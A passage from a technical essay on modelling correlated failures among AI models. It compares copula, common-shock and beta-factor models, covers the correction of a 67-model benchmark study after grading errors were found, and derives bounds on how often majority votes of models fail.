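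The normal distribution also guarantees a limit above zero. U has no maximum, so some inputs have a difficulty above one half however accurate the models are. More generally, according to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), shared causes of error put a floor under the vote's error rate exactly when they can push the voters below chance. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, no input had a difficulty above 10%, so a large enough vote would almost never be wrong. A Gaussian copula fitted to such a population would wrongly predict a floor.

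### Tail dependence and the Clayton copula

If two models become ever more accurate while their copula stays the same, does the failure of one remain a warning about the other? Tail dependence measures this. It is the limit, as v approaches zero, of the probability that V_2 ≤ v given that V_1 ≤ v:

λ = lim K(v, v)/v

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever r is below 1. When errors are very rare, a model that fails has usually only just crossed its threshold t. If the first model's score is t, the second model's score has mean rt and standard deviation √(1 − r²). The second model therefore fails only if its score is at least t√((1 − r)/(1 + r)) standard deviations above its mean. That distance grows without limit as t increases, so the probability that the second model also fails approaches zero.

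The Clayton copula behaves differently. It has one parameter, γ, which is greater than zero:

K(v_1, …, v_m) = (v_1^(−γ) + … + v_m^(−γ) − m + 1)^(−1/γ)

Its tail dependence is λ = 2^(−1/γ). With γ = 1 and two models with error rate p, the probability that the second fails when the first does is 1/(2 − p), which never drops below one half. At the judges' error rate, this copula is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian one with r = 0.6, but the two separate quickly as errors become rarer:

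| Error rate of each model | Second fails when first does, Gaussian (r = 0.6) | Second fails when first does, Clayton (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 59% | 60% |
| 5% | 31% | 51% |
| 1% | 19% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

An analyst who measures dependence on a hard test and applies it to easy everyday inputs is relying on the lower rows of this table, and cannot check those rows with the hard test. When each model fails one time in a thousand, the choice of copula changes the estimated joint failure rate by a factor of five.

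The Clayton copula, like the Gaussian model, can be described with a hidden difficulty variable. Each input has a value G, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape 1/γ and scale 1. Given G, each model with error rate p fails independently with probability exp(−G(p^(−γ) − 1)), so inputs with G near zero are the hard ones. Averaging the binomial probability over G gives P(S ≥ k) as before, and the same recursion handles unequal error rates. This copula is simple, but it uses a single γ for every pair of models.

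Tail dependence does not always raise the all-fail rate. The Clayton copula fitted to the judges' error rate and φ has γ = 0.96 and λ = 0.48. It predicts that all nine judges are wrong on 4.8% of items, slightly fewer than the Gaussian copula predicts. Under both copulas, as under the Beta curve, the all-fail rate falls towards zero as the pool grows.

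## How is a failure with one shared cause modelled?

Suppose five agents look up facts with the same search tool, and the tool returns an outdated page. All five will probably repeat the outdated fact, and so would a sixth. Common-shock models suit this case because they include an event, the shock, that makes all the models fail at once. The Beta curve and the Gaussian copula don't suit it well, because both imply that the all-fail rate falls towards zero as the pool grows.

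### The simplest model

On each input, a shock occurs with probability π and every model fails. If there is no shock, each model fails independently with probability q. The marginal error rate is therefore

p = π + (1 − π)q

The difficulty of an input is either 1 or q, so its variance is π(1 − π)(1 − q)². Dividing this by p(1 − p), and using 1 − p = (1 − π)(1 − q), gives

φ = π(1 − q)/p

The all-fail rate and the probability of a threshold failure are

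A = π + (1 − π)q^m

P(S ≥ k) = π + (1 − π) Σ C(m, s) q^s (1 − q)^(m − s)

where the sum runs from s = k to s = m and k is at least 1. As m grows, q^m vanishes but π stays, so the all-fail rate never falls below π, however many models join the pool.

With π = 1% and q = 4%, each model has an error rate of about 5%, and φ is only 0.19. A majority of five models is wrong on 1.06% of inputs, compared with 0.11% for independent models with the same error rate. Using nine models lowers the majority's error rate from 1.06% to 1.00%, and only a smaller π would reduce it further.

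### The beta factor and its relatives

Reliability engineers have used such models since the 1970s, when Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor for redundant equipment, such as two pumps that do the same job. The beta factor is the share of one component's failures that come from a common shock, so β = π/p. Since φ = β(1 − q), the beta factor and the phi coefficient are nearly equal when failures outside shocks are rare.

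Equipment fails over time, so engineers usually work with failure rates instead of probabilities per input. Several later models drop the assumption that a shock disables everything:

| Model | Parameters | Effect of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | Failure rate of a component; β | Disables every component |
| Binomial failure rate | Rate of individual failures; rate of shocks; probability h that a shock disables a given component | Disables each component independently with probability h |
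| Alpha factor | α_1, …, α_m, the shares of failure events that involve exactly 1, …, m components | Disables any number of components |
| Multiple Greek letter | β, the probability that a failure also affects at least one other component; γ, the probability that it then affects at least two others; and so on | Disables any number of components |
| Marshall-Olkin | A shock rate for every possible group of components | Disables exactly the members of the group |

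If a shock can spare some models, the all-fail rate falls toward zero as the pool grows. With h = 0.9, a shock disables all of five models 59% of the time, but all of 20 models only 12% of the time. The failure rate of a majority vote still stays at about π or higher, because nearly every shock to a large pool disables more than half of the models.

The Marshall-Olkin distribution is the most general model in the table. For AI models that answer separate inputs, each group G can have its own shock, which occurs with probability π_G independently of the other shocks. Model i is right only if no shock hits any group it belongs to, so its probability of being right, 1 − p_i, is the product of 1 − π_G over those groups.

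Suppose that one company makes models A and B and another makes model C. A shock hits all three with probability 1%, another hits only A and B with probability 2%, and each model also fails by itself with probability 3%. A and B then fail together on 3.1% of inputs, and A and C on 1.1%. Unlike the one-factor copula, the distribution can represent such company effects, but it needs 2^m − 1 parameters for m models, as many as a full description of joint failure.

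The choice between these models matters more as the number of components grows. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, compared several special cases of the Marshall-Olkin distribution in which 20% of a component's failures also disabled any given other component. In systems of 30 components, the first failure involved 1.2 components on average under the all-or-nothing model and 6.0 under the binomial failure rate model. The two models agree on how any two components fail together, but they differ for larger groups. In the all-or-nothing model, most failures involved a single component and a few involved all of them. In their version of the binomial model, all failures came from shocks that each disabled about a fifth of the components.

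### How safety engineers estimate the parameters

Industrial plants often have too few failures to estimate β by counting them, so engineers use a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions about physical separation, diversity of design, staff training and similar factors. The total score gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers (the controllers that trigger the safety response) and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

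These ranges may be too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values between 11% and 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 handbook.

Even with field data, the estimate of β depends on how the engineer counts shared failures. Among the level transmitters that Hauge and colleagues reviewed, 54 had dangerous failures that no automatic check had detected. Three shared events caused 13 of these failures, disabling nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Another standard formula counts every shared event as two failures, whatever its size, and gives 6/(41 + 6), or 13%. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared event disables the whole group, so any β calculated from events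 that disable only part of a group is a compromise.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear analysts in the United States mostly use the alpha-factor or multiple Greek letter model. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of failures for the nuclear regulator. To estimate α_k, analysts divide the number of events in which exactly k components failed by the total number of failure events, then combine the result with a prior distribution because shared failures are rare. The number of shared failures fell from 32.8 a year between 1997 and 2001 to 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020, which makes the parameters harder to estimate.

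For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, α_2 is about 1.1%. In a pair of pumps, this corresponds to a β of about 2.1%, since each shared event contains two failures. Ma and colleagues also give α_2 by cause for the same pumps: 3.5% among failures with environmental causes, 1.9% among those due to human error and 1.5% among those due to design.

Counting shared failures in this way would not work for most AI models, because they fail often enough for their failures to coincide by chance. Pumps fail so rarely that two failures found in the same test probably have a common cause. On Kohli's panel of nine judges, two or more judges were wrong on 80% of the items that any judge got wrong. For independent judges with the same average error rate, the share would be 87%.

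### Shared components in AI systems

Two AI systems may depend on the same underlying model, the same tools and the same hosting service. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat each shared component as a separate source of shocks. Their example is an AI auditor that checks another AI system and may overlook the same faults. If component c makes both systems miss a fault with probability π_c, and the components act independently, the total shock probability is

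π = 1 − Π(1 − π_c)

For example, if a shared model family contributes 3%, shared tools 1% and shared hosting 0.5%, then π is 4.45%. Moving the auditor to a different model family would lower π to 1.5%. Adding more auditors with the same components would not bring the joint miss rate below 4.45%.

The formula shows which change would help most, but nobody can yet estimate the individual π_c values, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. The formula also overstates π if two components fail through the same mechanism. And it implies that systems with no shared components fail independently, which Eckhardt and Lee's theory gives good reason to doubt.

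*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) studies a vote among three agents that classify chemical hazards. It adapts the beta factor to unequal error rates by defining it as a share of the strongest agent's failures. This makes sense because a shock that makes every agent fail cannot happen more often than the strongest agent fails. The share is assumed rather than measured, and is meant to be varied in the calculation.

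Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, model a shared cause that makes each agent more likely to fail but not certain to, as in the binomial failure rate model. Nine simulated agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases they share misleading evidence, and each is then wrong with probability 80%. The misleading evidence raises a single agent's overall error rate from 20% to 26%, and the majority's from 1.96% to 11.57%.

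The strength of the shock also affects how reliable a unanimous vote is. When the agents are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, 10% of unanimous votes are wrong, slightly below the rate for all votes. At 90%, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, twice the overall rate of 11.75%. In that case, if only some answers can be checked, checking unanimous votes helps more than checking close ones. Krishnamaneni and Kurni found that checking 24% of cases left an error rate of 6.7% when the most valuable checks came first, and 10.0% when the closest votes were checked first.

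### The shock model applied to nine judges

Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's panel to estimate how large the beta factor might be for models from different companies. The panel's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which implies a φ of 0.44. Assuming a 10% error rate, they get π = 4.6% and β = 0.46. They compare this β with the range of 0.005 to 0.05 that IEC 61508 gives for diverse programmable electronics.

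The comparison is imperfect. According to the publisher's description of the standard, IEC (2010), the relevant annex covers only hardware-related common cause failures. A part can wear out in one machine and not in an identical one, whereas a wrong answer from an AI model is more like a design error. Hauge and colleagues also found field values well above the standard's range for logic solvers.

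A bigger problem is that the all-or-nothing model does not fit the panel. Solving the equations for p and φ gives

π = φp / (1 − p + φp)

With the panel's actual error rate of 32.5% and φ of 0.391, π is 15.8% and q is 19.8%. The model therefore predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 15.8% of items, because independent failures add almost nothing (q⁹ is less than one in a million). All nine were actually wrong on 5.1% of items.

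The next table compares this fit with a softer model, in which the shock hits 24% of items and gives each judge an 84% chance of being wrong. The softer model has an extra parameter, chosen here to reproduce the observed all-fail rate.

| Judges wrong | Items observed | All-or-nothing shock | Softer shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 116 | 160 |
| 1 | 140 | 257 | 271 |
| 2 | 103 | 253 | 204 |
| 3 | 108 | 146 | 90 |
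| 4 | 68 | 54 | 27 |
| 5 to 8 | 240 | 16 | 197 |
| 9 | 51 | 158 | 51 |

Much of the correlation between the judges came from the 240 items on which most of them, but not all, were wrong. The all-or-nothing model gives such items almost no probability, so it can match the correlation only by greatly overestimating how often all nine judges fail together. It still underestimates how often at least five judges are wrong, predicting 17.4% when the actual rate is 29.1%.

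The softer shock corrects most of this, but it still predicts far too few items on which no AI model was wrong. Both shock models give every item without a shock the same difficulty, while the real items seem to range from very easy to very hard. The beta-binomial model fits much better, with one fewer parameter than the softer shock model.

The panel's failure counts also put a tighter limit on the beta factor. Shocks that disable every judge can't be more common than items that every judge got wrong, so π is at most about 5.1% and β at most about 0.16. This limit on β is still three times the top of the range Ghanem and Al-Bander quote, but similar to the values from the oil and gas installations.

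### A shared defect or a hard question?

Correlations between pairs of models give only the largest possible value of π. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a Beta distribution of difficulty that has the same error rate (10%) and correlation as their shock model but no shocks at all:

| Number of reviewers | All miss the fault, shock model | All miss the fault, Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
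| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Testing only two models cannot distinguish these explanations. Testing a larger pool makes them easier to distinguish, because on an input with a difficulty of 95%, nine models all fail 63% of the time, but 50 models all fail only 8% of the time. An input on which every model in a very large pool fails is therefore probably one on which failure is almost certain.

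The counts still do not show why failure is certain. The models may share a defect, the question may be impossible to answer from the information given, or the answer key may be wrong. (Chen interprets an unexpectedly high all-fail rate among 67 models as a shock, but a small group of extremely hard questions could produce the same rate.)

The remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a faulty search tool, giving one of them a different tool should remove many of the joint failures. If the question is too hard, the operator needs better models, more information in the prompt or a person to take over. An operator can test a suspected component by replacing only that component and running the same inputs again.

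*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) instead uses statistics to separate shared defects from shared difficulty. Copies of one language model judged a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and some teammates were harder to judge than others. An item response model that included only each teammate's difficulty and each model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would occur if errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 made 1.66 times as many joint errors as this model predicted, while Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. Mixing different models removed the excess but not the larger increase due to difficulty. The method would count a defect common to all the tested models as difficulty, so it can only find defects that some of them lack.

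The pattern of failures over many inputs can also point to a defect. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different programming languages, where both programs in each pair had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If each program independently had a 40% chance of failing on each of several hundred hard inputs, two programs would almost never fail on exactly the same ones. The programs in these 81 pairs more likely shared a mistake that remained despite the change of language.

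## Do models fitted to pairs predict how often every model fails?

A beta-binomial model, a copula and a shock model can all match the same error rates and pairwise correlations but predict different rates at which all the AI models fail together. More data on pairs would not show which prediction is right, because pairwise data do not determine that rate for three or more AI models.

Suppose that three models are each wrong half the time and that any two of them fail independently, so each pair fails together on a quarter of inputs. Let two coin tosses decide whether the first two models fail. The third model can then follow any of three rules:

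| Models failing | Third fails when exactly one of the others fails | Third fails independently | Third fails when the others both fail or both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Every column has the same error rates and the same joint error rate for each pair. The phi coefficient and the latent correlation are zero in every column, yet the all-fail rate is 0, 1/8 or 1/4. Mixing the two outer columns gives any rate between 0 and 1/4. Chen uses the outer columns to prove that error rates for single models and pairs don't determine the all-fail rate, and extends the proof to larger pools by adding independent models.

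The all-fail rate that a model fitted to pairs predicts depends partly on the shape of the distribution it assumes. Only measurements can show whether that assumption is good.

### A test with 67 models

The largest such test appeared in June 2026, but Chen withdrew its main result in September. It used 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and a program compared each final answer with a reference answer.

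By the June count, all 67 models missed 17 questions, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen compared this with three copulas fitted to pairs:

| | All-fail rate | Questions out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| June count | 5.2% | 17 |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 2.1% | 7 |
| Gaussian copula with a full correlation matrix | 2.3% | 8 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 9 |
| September count, after an audit | 0% | 0 |

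In June, the one-factor copula seemed to underestimate the all-fail rate by a factor of about 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Chen also drew random groups of different sizes from the pool. Groups of two showed no shortfall, which is guaranteed when the copula is fitted to pairs, but the shortfall grew steadily with group size.

Two further tests seemed to confirm the pattern. On harder mathematics problems, all the models missed the same 13 of 298 questions, 8.3 times as many as the one-factor model predicted. Chen warned against interpreting this ratio as evidence of stronger dependence, because the fitted correlation was lower on these problems (0.69 instead of 0.78). With a correlation of 0.78, the ratio would have been 3.3. On a set of 63 programming problems, all 18 models failed the same five, 3.1 times as many as predicted.

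### The false 32-fold gap

An earlier version of the analysis put the shortfall on MATH-500 at a factor of 32 instead of 2.5 because it used the mean φ between the models (0.53) in the copula in place of the mean latent correlation (0.78). That substitution gives an all-fail rate of 0.16%.

This mistake cut the predicted all-fail rate of the nine judges to a third of its correct value, and its effect is much larger with 67 models. All 67 have an even chance of failing together on an input only if each fails on it with a probability of about 99%. If every model has an error rate of 25%, a latent correlation of 0.78 makes 2.3% of inputs that hard, while a correlation of 0.53 makes only 0.1% that hard. For two models, the same mistake would lower the predicted joint error rate by only a quarter, from 16.5% to 12.4%.

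The wrong correlation therefore accounted for a factor of 13 in the original gap. The remaining 2.5 needed another explanation.

### The common-shock argument

Chen attributed this to a common shock. As the pool grows, the shock model's all-fail rate levels off at π, the probability of the shock, while the Gaussian copula's falls to zero. A copula matched to the shock model's pairs must therefore increasingly underestimate its all-fail rate.

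In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and two reviewers miss the same fault 4.9% of the time under both the shock model and the Gaussian copula. The two models diverge quickly as reviewers are added. The probability that nine reviewers all miss the same fault is 4.6% under the shock model and 1.2% under the Gaussian copula, a ratio of about 4. For 67 reviewers, the probabilities are 4.6% and 0.2%, a ratio of about 20.

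Chen also proves that the ratio eventually rises with every added model, though one step of the proof is wrong. That step assumes that each new model multiplies the copula's all-fail rate by a factor that converges to a limit below 1. But the factor approaches 1, because a normal distribution of difficulty has no maximum. The conclusion still holds, because the factor approaches 1 much more slowly than the corresponding factor in the shock model.

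Tail dependence seemed an unlikely alternative explanation, because the Clayton copula has it and still predicted only half of the June count. But a growing shortfall does not prove a shock. Any model that matches the pairs but underestimates how hard the hardest inputs are will have no error for two models and a growing error as more are added.

### Seventeen questions that no model could get right

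In September, Chen published a correction in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), a page that accompanies the paper. All 17 joint failures were evaluation errors. One came from a truncated answer and the other 16 from grading defects, such as the reference answers "x=5" and "864 inches²", which no response could match. After the correction, each of the 330 questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

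Defects in the benchmark or grader act like a shock that makes every model fail, however many there are. Any smooth curve therefore underestimates how often all the models fail, and the gap grows as models are added. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model errors from grader errors and benchmark errors, and only model errors belong in an estimate of joint failure.

The faults also affected many questions beyond those 17. In June no model was right on more than 276 of the 330 questions, but the best model is now right on 326. At least 50 of that model's marks must have changed, so the error rates and correlations used to fit the copulas were also unreliable. We therefore can't use the predictions of 2.1% to 2.6% to infer what a copula would predict from correctly graded answers.

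The corrected test can't replace the old one either. The best model missed only four questions, so all 67 could have failed together on at most four. No joint failures remain, so the data can't show that a copula predicts too few. They could show that one predicts too many, but only if it predicts a rate above about 1.1%, the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of zero in 330.

The supporting results disappeared too, including an experiment in which free-response science questions had seemed to produce more joint failures than multiple-choice ones. In the harder mathematics set and the programming set, each problem is now solved by at least one model. Chen had kept only programming problems whose reference solution passed the grader, but a grader can accept that solution and still reject other correct outputs. The audit therefore added special checkers for problems with several correct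 outputs. Across all the benchmarks, the only remaining question that every model missed is one out of 124 in MMLU-Pro, and raters judged it ambiguous.

Even before the audit, a few marking errors could have changed the June result. The count differed from the one-factor prediction by ten questions, or 3% of the test. *Fantastic bugs*, a Stanford page on faulty benchmarks, reports that as many as 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular school mathematics test, are flawed. Chen's interval of 1.7 to 3.4 did not account for marking errors, because resampling the questions measures only sampling variation and assumes that every mark is correct.

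Another weakness was that the average correlation came from a mixture of strong and weak models. Whether all 67 models fail on a question depends mostly on the strongest few, since a weak model usually fails on the questions they get wrong. But only 15 of the 2,211 pairs used to calculate the average consist of two of the six models that Chen classes as frontier models.

Faulty answer keys do not explain all shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Faulty keys can affect the all-fail rate more than this average, because that rate depends on a handful of questions and faulty keys are concentrated among them.

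### Where the choice of model matters

Kohli's panel of nine judges provides a better test, with 51 joint failures in 1,000 items. The table compares the models fitted to the panel's average error rate and correlation. The last column shows each fitted model extended to a pool of 67 similar judges, which nobody has tested.

| | No judge wrong | At least five wrong | All nine wrong | All of 67 similar judges wrong |
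|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 29.0% | 29.1% | 5.1% | |
| Independent | 2.9% | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| Beta-binomial | 28.8% | 29.1% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 28.3% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Clayton copula | 28.8% | 29.1% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| All-or-nothing shock | 11.6% | 17.4% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The three smooth models predict all the observed figures well, and their predictions would still be close to each other for a pool of 67 AI models. The shock model's predictions are far off for every figure.

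This doesn't rule out a small shock in addition to ordinary difficulty. If 1% of items made every judge fail, the beta-binomial prediction for nine judges would rise from 4.7% to about 5.7%, and both figures are within one standard error of the observed 5.1%. With 67 judges, the same shock would raise the prediction from 0.6% to 1.6%, which a test of 1,000 items would probably detect. A shock is much easier to detect with a large pool, but the results are also much more sensitive to bad answer keys for the same reason.

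The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed far less often than the judges, on about 0.07% of inputs. The first row of the next table comes from averaging their published failure counts over every possible group of two, three or five programs. The last row uses the two-group mixture from earlier, and the other fitted rows use only the programs' average error rate and average joint error rate.

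| Inputs per billion on which the whole group fails | Two programs | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 13,000 | 1,100 | 7.8 |
| Beta-binomial | 13,000 | 460 | 1.7 |
| Clayton copula | 13,000 | 820 | 18 |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 13,000 | 930 | 30 |
| All-or-nothing shock | 13,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Two-group mixture | 13,200 | 1,120 | 8.5 |

Predictions for groups of five depend heavily on the choice of model. The beta-binomial model predicts less than a quarter of the observed rate, the Gaussian copula about four times the observed rate, and the shock model 1,600 times. The Gaussian copula slightly underestimates how often three programs fail together but greatly overestimates how often five do, so a model that predicts well for one group size may not do so for another.

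When errors are rare, the rate at which pairs fail together gives little information about how hard the hardest inputs are. If a share w of inputs is hard, and each program independently fails on a hard input with probability d, hard inputs add wd² to the probability that a pair fails together. In the two-group mixture, w is 0.17% and d is 8.7%, which gives 13 joint failures per million inputs. The rate for pairs would be the same if 0.0013% of inputs made every program fail. For five programs, however, wd⁵ is about 8 per billion in the first case and 13,000 per billion in the second.

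The judges' high error rate limits such differences. Their errors are spread over so many items that the smooth curves have similar shapes once they are matched to the pairs. A good fit on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that the same type of model will work for a system that rarely fails.

The format of the task may also matter. The judges chose among three labels, so a judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time, which makes it less likely that all nine fail. Guesses on open-ended mathematics problems are almost never right. On the other hand, an "error" by the judges was sometimes a minority opinion. On the 51 items that all nine got wrong, Kohli found that an average of 35.3% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Because the panel and the MATH-500 test differ in pool size, format and error rate at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference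 matters.

### Is there evidence of shocks beyond difficulty?

Turkmen and colleagues had found that a Gaussian copula closely reproduced the failure counts of language models. In June, Chen's result seemed to contradict this, but the audit removes the contradiction. Turkmen and colleagues also repeated their check for 13 models on MMLU, a general exam, under six combinations of run and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). The predicted failure counts stayed close to the real ones each time, so the fit seems stable.

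Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested whether models' errors are still related after accounting for shared difficulty. Across 27,842 questions, the median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498. After fitting an item response model to account for each question's difficulty, the median correlation between the models' residuals was −0.018. These measures differ, so the size of the drop means little, but a residual correlation so close to zero suggests that difficulty explains most of the dependence between typical pairs. In a new panel of ten models, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

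The predicted all-fail rate can be wrong even if the remaining correlation is exactly zero. The three distributions at the start of this section all have zero correlation between pairs, but in one of them all the models fail together twice as often as independent models would.

Some conditions seem to produce a shock. When Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner presents this as proof that such a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in deployment.

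A follow-up paper, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), is closer to the example of several agents that rely on one faulty search tool. Eight deployed systems tried to repair corrupted records. In one condition, they all received the same corrupted version of a record, and in the other, each received a version drawn separately from the same pool.

| | Separate versions | Same version |
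|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one system | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The average failure rate hardly changed, but the all-fail rate rose by half. Testing the systems one at a time would not have revealed this increase. The result is tentative because the records were synthetic and the study did not meet its own criteria for confirmation. It still suggests that estimates made with separate inputs can be too low for systems that share a source of information.

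### Improving the fit for the largest failures

One remedy is to give the hardest inputs a class of their own. Let h be the share of inputs in this class and d their difficulty, and let a smooth model, such as the beta-binomial, describe the rest. The all-fail rate is then

A = h d^m + (1 − h) A_smooth

where A_smooth is the all-fail rate of the smooth model. With d = 1 the hard class is a shock, and with a smaller d it is a group of very difficult questions. A small test pool may not reveal which. An analyst who tests nine models and wants to predict the failures of 67 is largely guessing d, so it helps to test more models than the system will use.

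Fitting the whole histogram of S, instead of only its average and the pairs, uses information that the pairs lack. But it can't correct a curve of the wrong shape, as the maximum-likelihood fit of the beta-binomial model to the 27 programs showed. An analyst should therefore compare several shapes and check each one's predictions for groups of three, four, five and more before relying on it for the full pool.

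A single set of correlations may also be too crude if models err in different ways on different kinds of input. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits separate latent correlation matrices to items in a good state and items in a bad state, roughly those a committee should accept and those it should reject. Some pairs of models, especially on factual questions, were more strongly correlated in the bad state. A matrix fitted to all items together would probably understate how often such models wrongly accept the same bad item. But with the data split, the estimated correlations were unstable where models voted almost the same way on every item, as many small ones did in mathematics and code.

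More flexible statistical models can also fit chance patterns in the test data, so their predictions need checking on new data. The same study split the questions into odd- and even-numbered halves for validation. Holding out questions this way shows whether a fit carries over to similar questions answered by the same AI models.

Holding out models tests whether the fit carries over to a different or larger pool. With 67 models, an analyst could use 20 to fit the dependence between failures, then predict how often groups drawn from the other 47 all fail, and then how often all 67 fail. The predictions can use the held-out models' own error rates, so that the test concerns only the dependence. A random split tests the fit on models of the same generation. Holding out the newest models, or all the models from one company, would better test whether the fit will hold for future models.

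Neither check would have caught the faulty reference answers in MATH-500. If no response can match a reference answer, the held-out models fail that question too, and splitting the questions at random puts about as many such answers in each half. Chen found the faulty answers by reading the questions every model missed.

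## What can be guaranteed without assuming a form of dependence?

Testing a fitted statistical model on held-out questions and AI models can reveal a bad fit, but it cannot prove that the fitted model is right about failures too rare to appear in the test. An analyst who needs a guarantee can instead compute the largest and smallest probabilities of a threshold failure among all joint distributions that agree with the measured failure rates. The true probability must lie between these two values, whatever makes the AI models fail together.

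### Bounds from error rates alone

All m models fail on an input only if the most accurate one does, so the all-fail rate A can't exceed the smallest error rate. The probability that at least one model succeeds is also at most the sum of the separate success rates. Together these two facts give the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p_1 + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ A ≤ min(p_1, …, p_m)

For two models with error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint error rate can be anything from 0% to 5%. The lower bound is rarely useful because it is zero whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100%. It was zero for every pair of probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested.

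Another kind of lower bound on the joint error rate doesn't require an answer key. Each model judges two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The lower bound on their joint error rate for false claims is then 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. The method misses the other four cases because at least one model accepted the false claim but rejected the true one. If either model has been trained to answer consistently, the bound may be close to zero.

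For a threshold failure, the upper bound follows from counting. The average number of failures per input is the sum of the error rates, and each threshold failure accounts for at least k of them, so

P(S ≥ k) ≤ (p_1 + … + p_m)/k

Five models with error rates of 10% produce 0.5 failures per input on average. A majority of them can therefore be wrong on up to 0.5/3, or 16.7%, of inputs, compared with 0.86% if they fail independently. The worst case occurs when exactly three models fail whenever any fail, and a majority vote is then wrong more often than any single model. At the other extreme, no three models ever fail together and the vote is never wrong. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues showed in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* that dependent classifiers can improve dramatically on the accuracy of their members.

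When error rates differ, a sharper bound is available, which Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, attribute to Rüger (1978). If at least k of m models fail, then at least k − r of the m − r most accurate ones must fail, so an analyst can apply the counting argument to those models for each r from 0 to k − 1 and keep the lowest result. For three models with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, counting all three limits the probability of a wrong majority to 35%/2, or 17.5%. But a wrong majority always includes a failure by at least one of the two most accurate models, which lowers the limit to 5% + 10% = 15%.

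### What joint failure rates add

If the analyst also knows p_ij, the probability that models i and j both fail, the same argument works with pairs. An input on which k models fail contains at least k(k − 1)/2 failing pairs. Therefore

P(S ≥ k) ≤ (sum of p_ij over all pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

Five models form ten pairs. If each pair fails together on 1% of inputs, as independent models with 10% error rates would, the upper bound on how often the majority is wrong drops from 16.7% to (10 × 1%)/3, or about 3.3%.

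Rates for larger groups narrow the range further. The next table shows the possible rates at which a majority is wrong for two sets of five models, where each model has an error rate of 10%. One set fails independently. The other follows a beta-binomial distribution with φ = 0.3, but the analyst doesn't know this and uses only the rates listed.

| Rates the analyst knows | Wrong majority, independent models | Wrong majority, φ = 0.3 |
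|---|---|---|
| Single models | 0% to 16.7% | 0% to 16.7% |
| Also pairs | 0% to 3.3% | 1.6% to 12.3% |
| Also groups of three | 0.1% to 1.0% | 1.9% to 10.0% |
| Also groups of four | 0.85% to 0.91% | 4.2% to 8.7% |
| Actual rate | 0.86% | 6.4% |

The range of possible values for the probability of joint failure is narrow when the models fail independently, because large groups then very rarely fail together. If their failures are correlated, the range stays wide even after the analyst has measured every group of four.

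Some of these limits have simple formulas. Let T_j be the sum of the joint failure rates over all groups of j models. Then P(S ≥ k) is at most T_k and at least T_k − k T_(k+1). *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) tightens the upper limit by also subtracting a share of T_(k+1) from it. For a majority of five models, the tighter limit is T_3 − 1.8 T_4, which gives the upper limits of 0.91% and 8.7% in the table.

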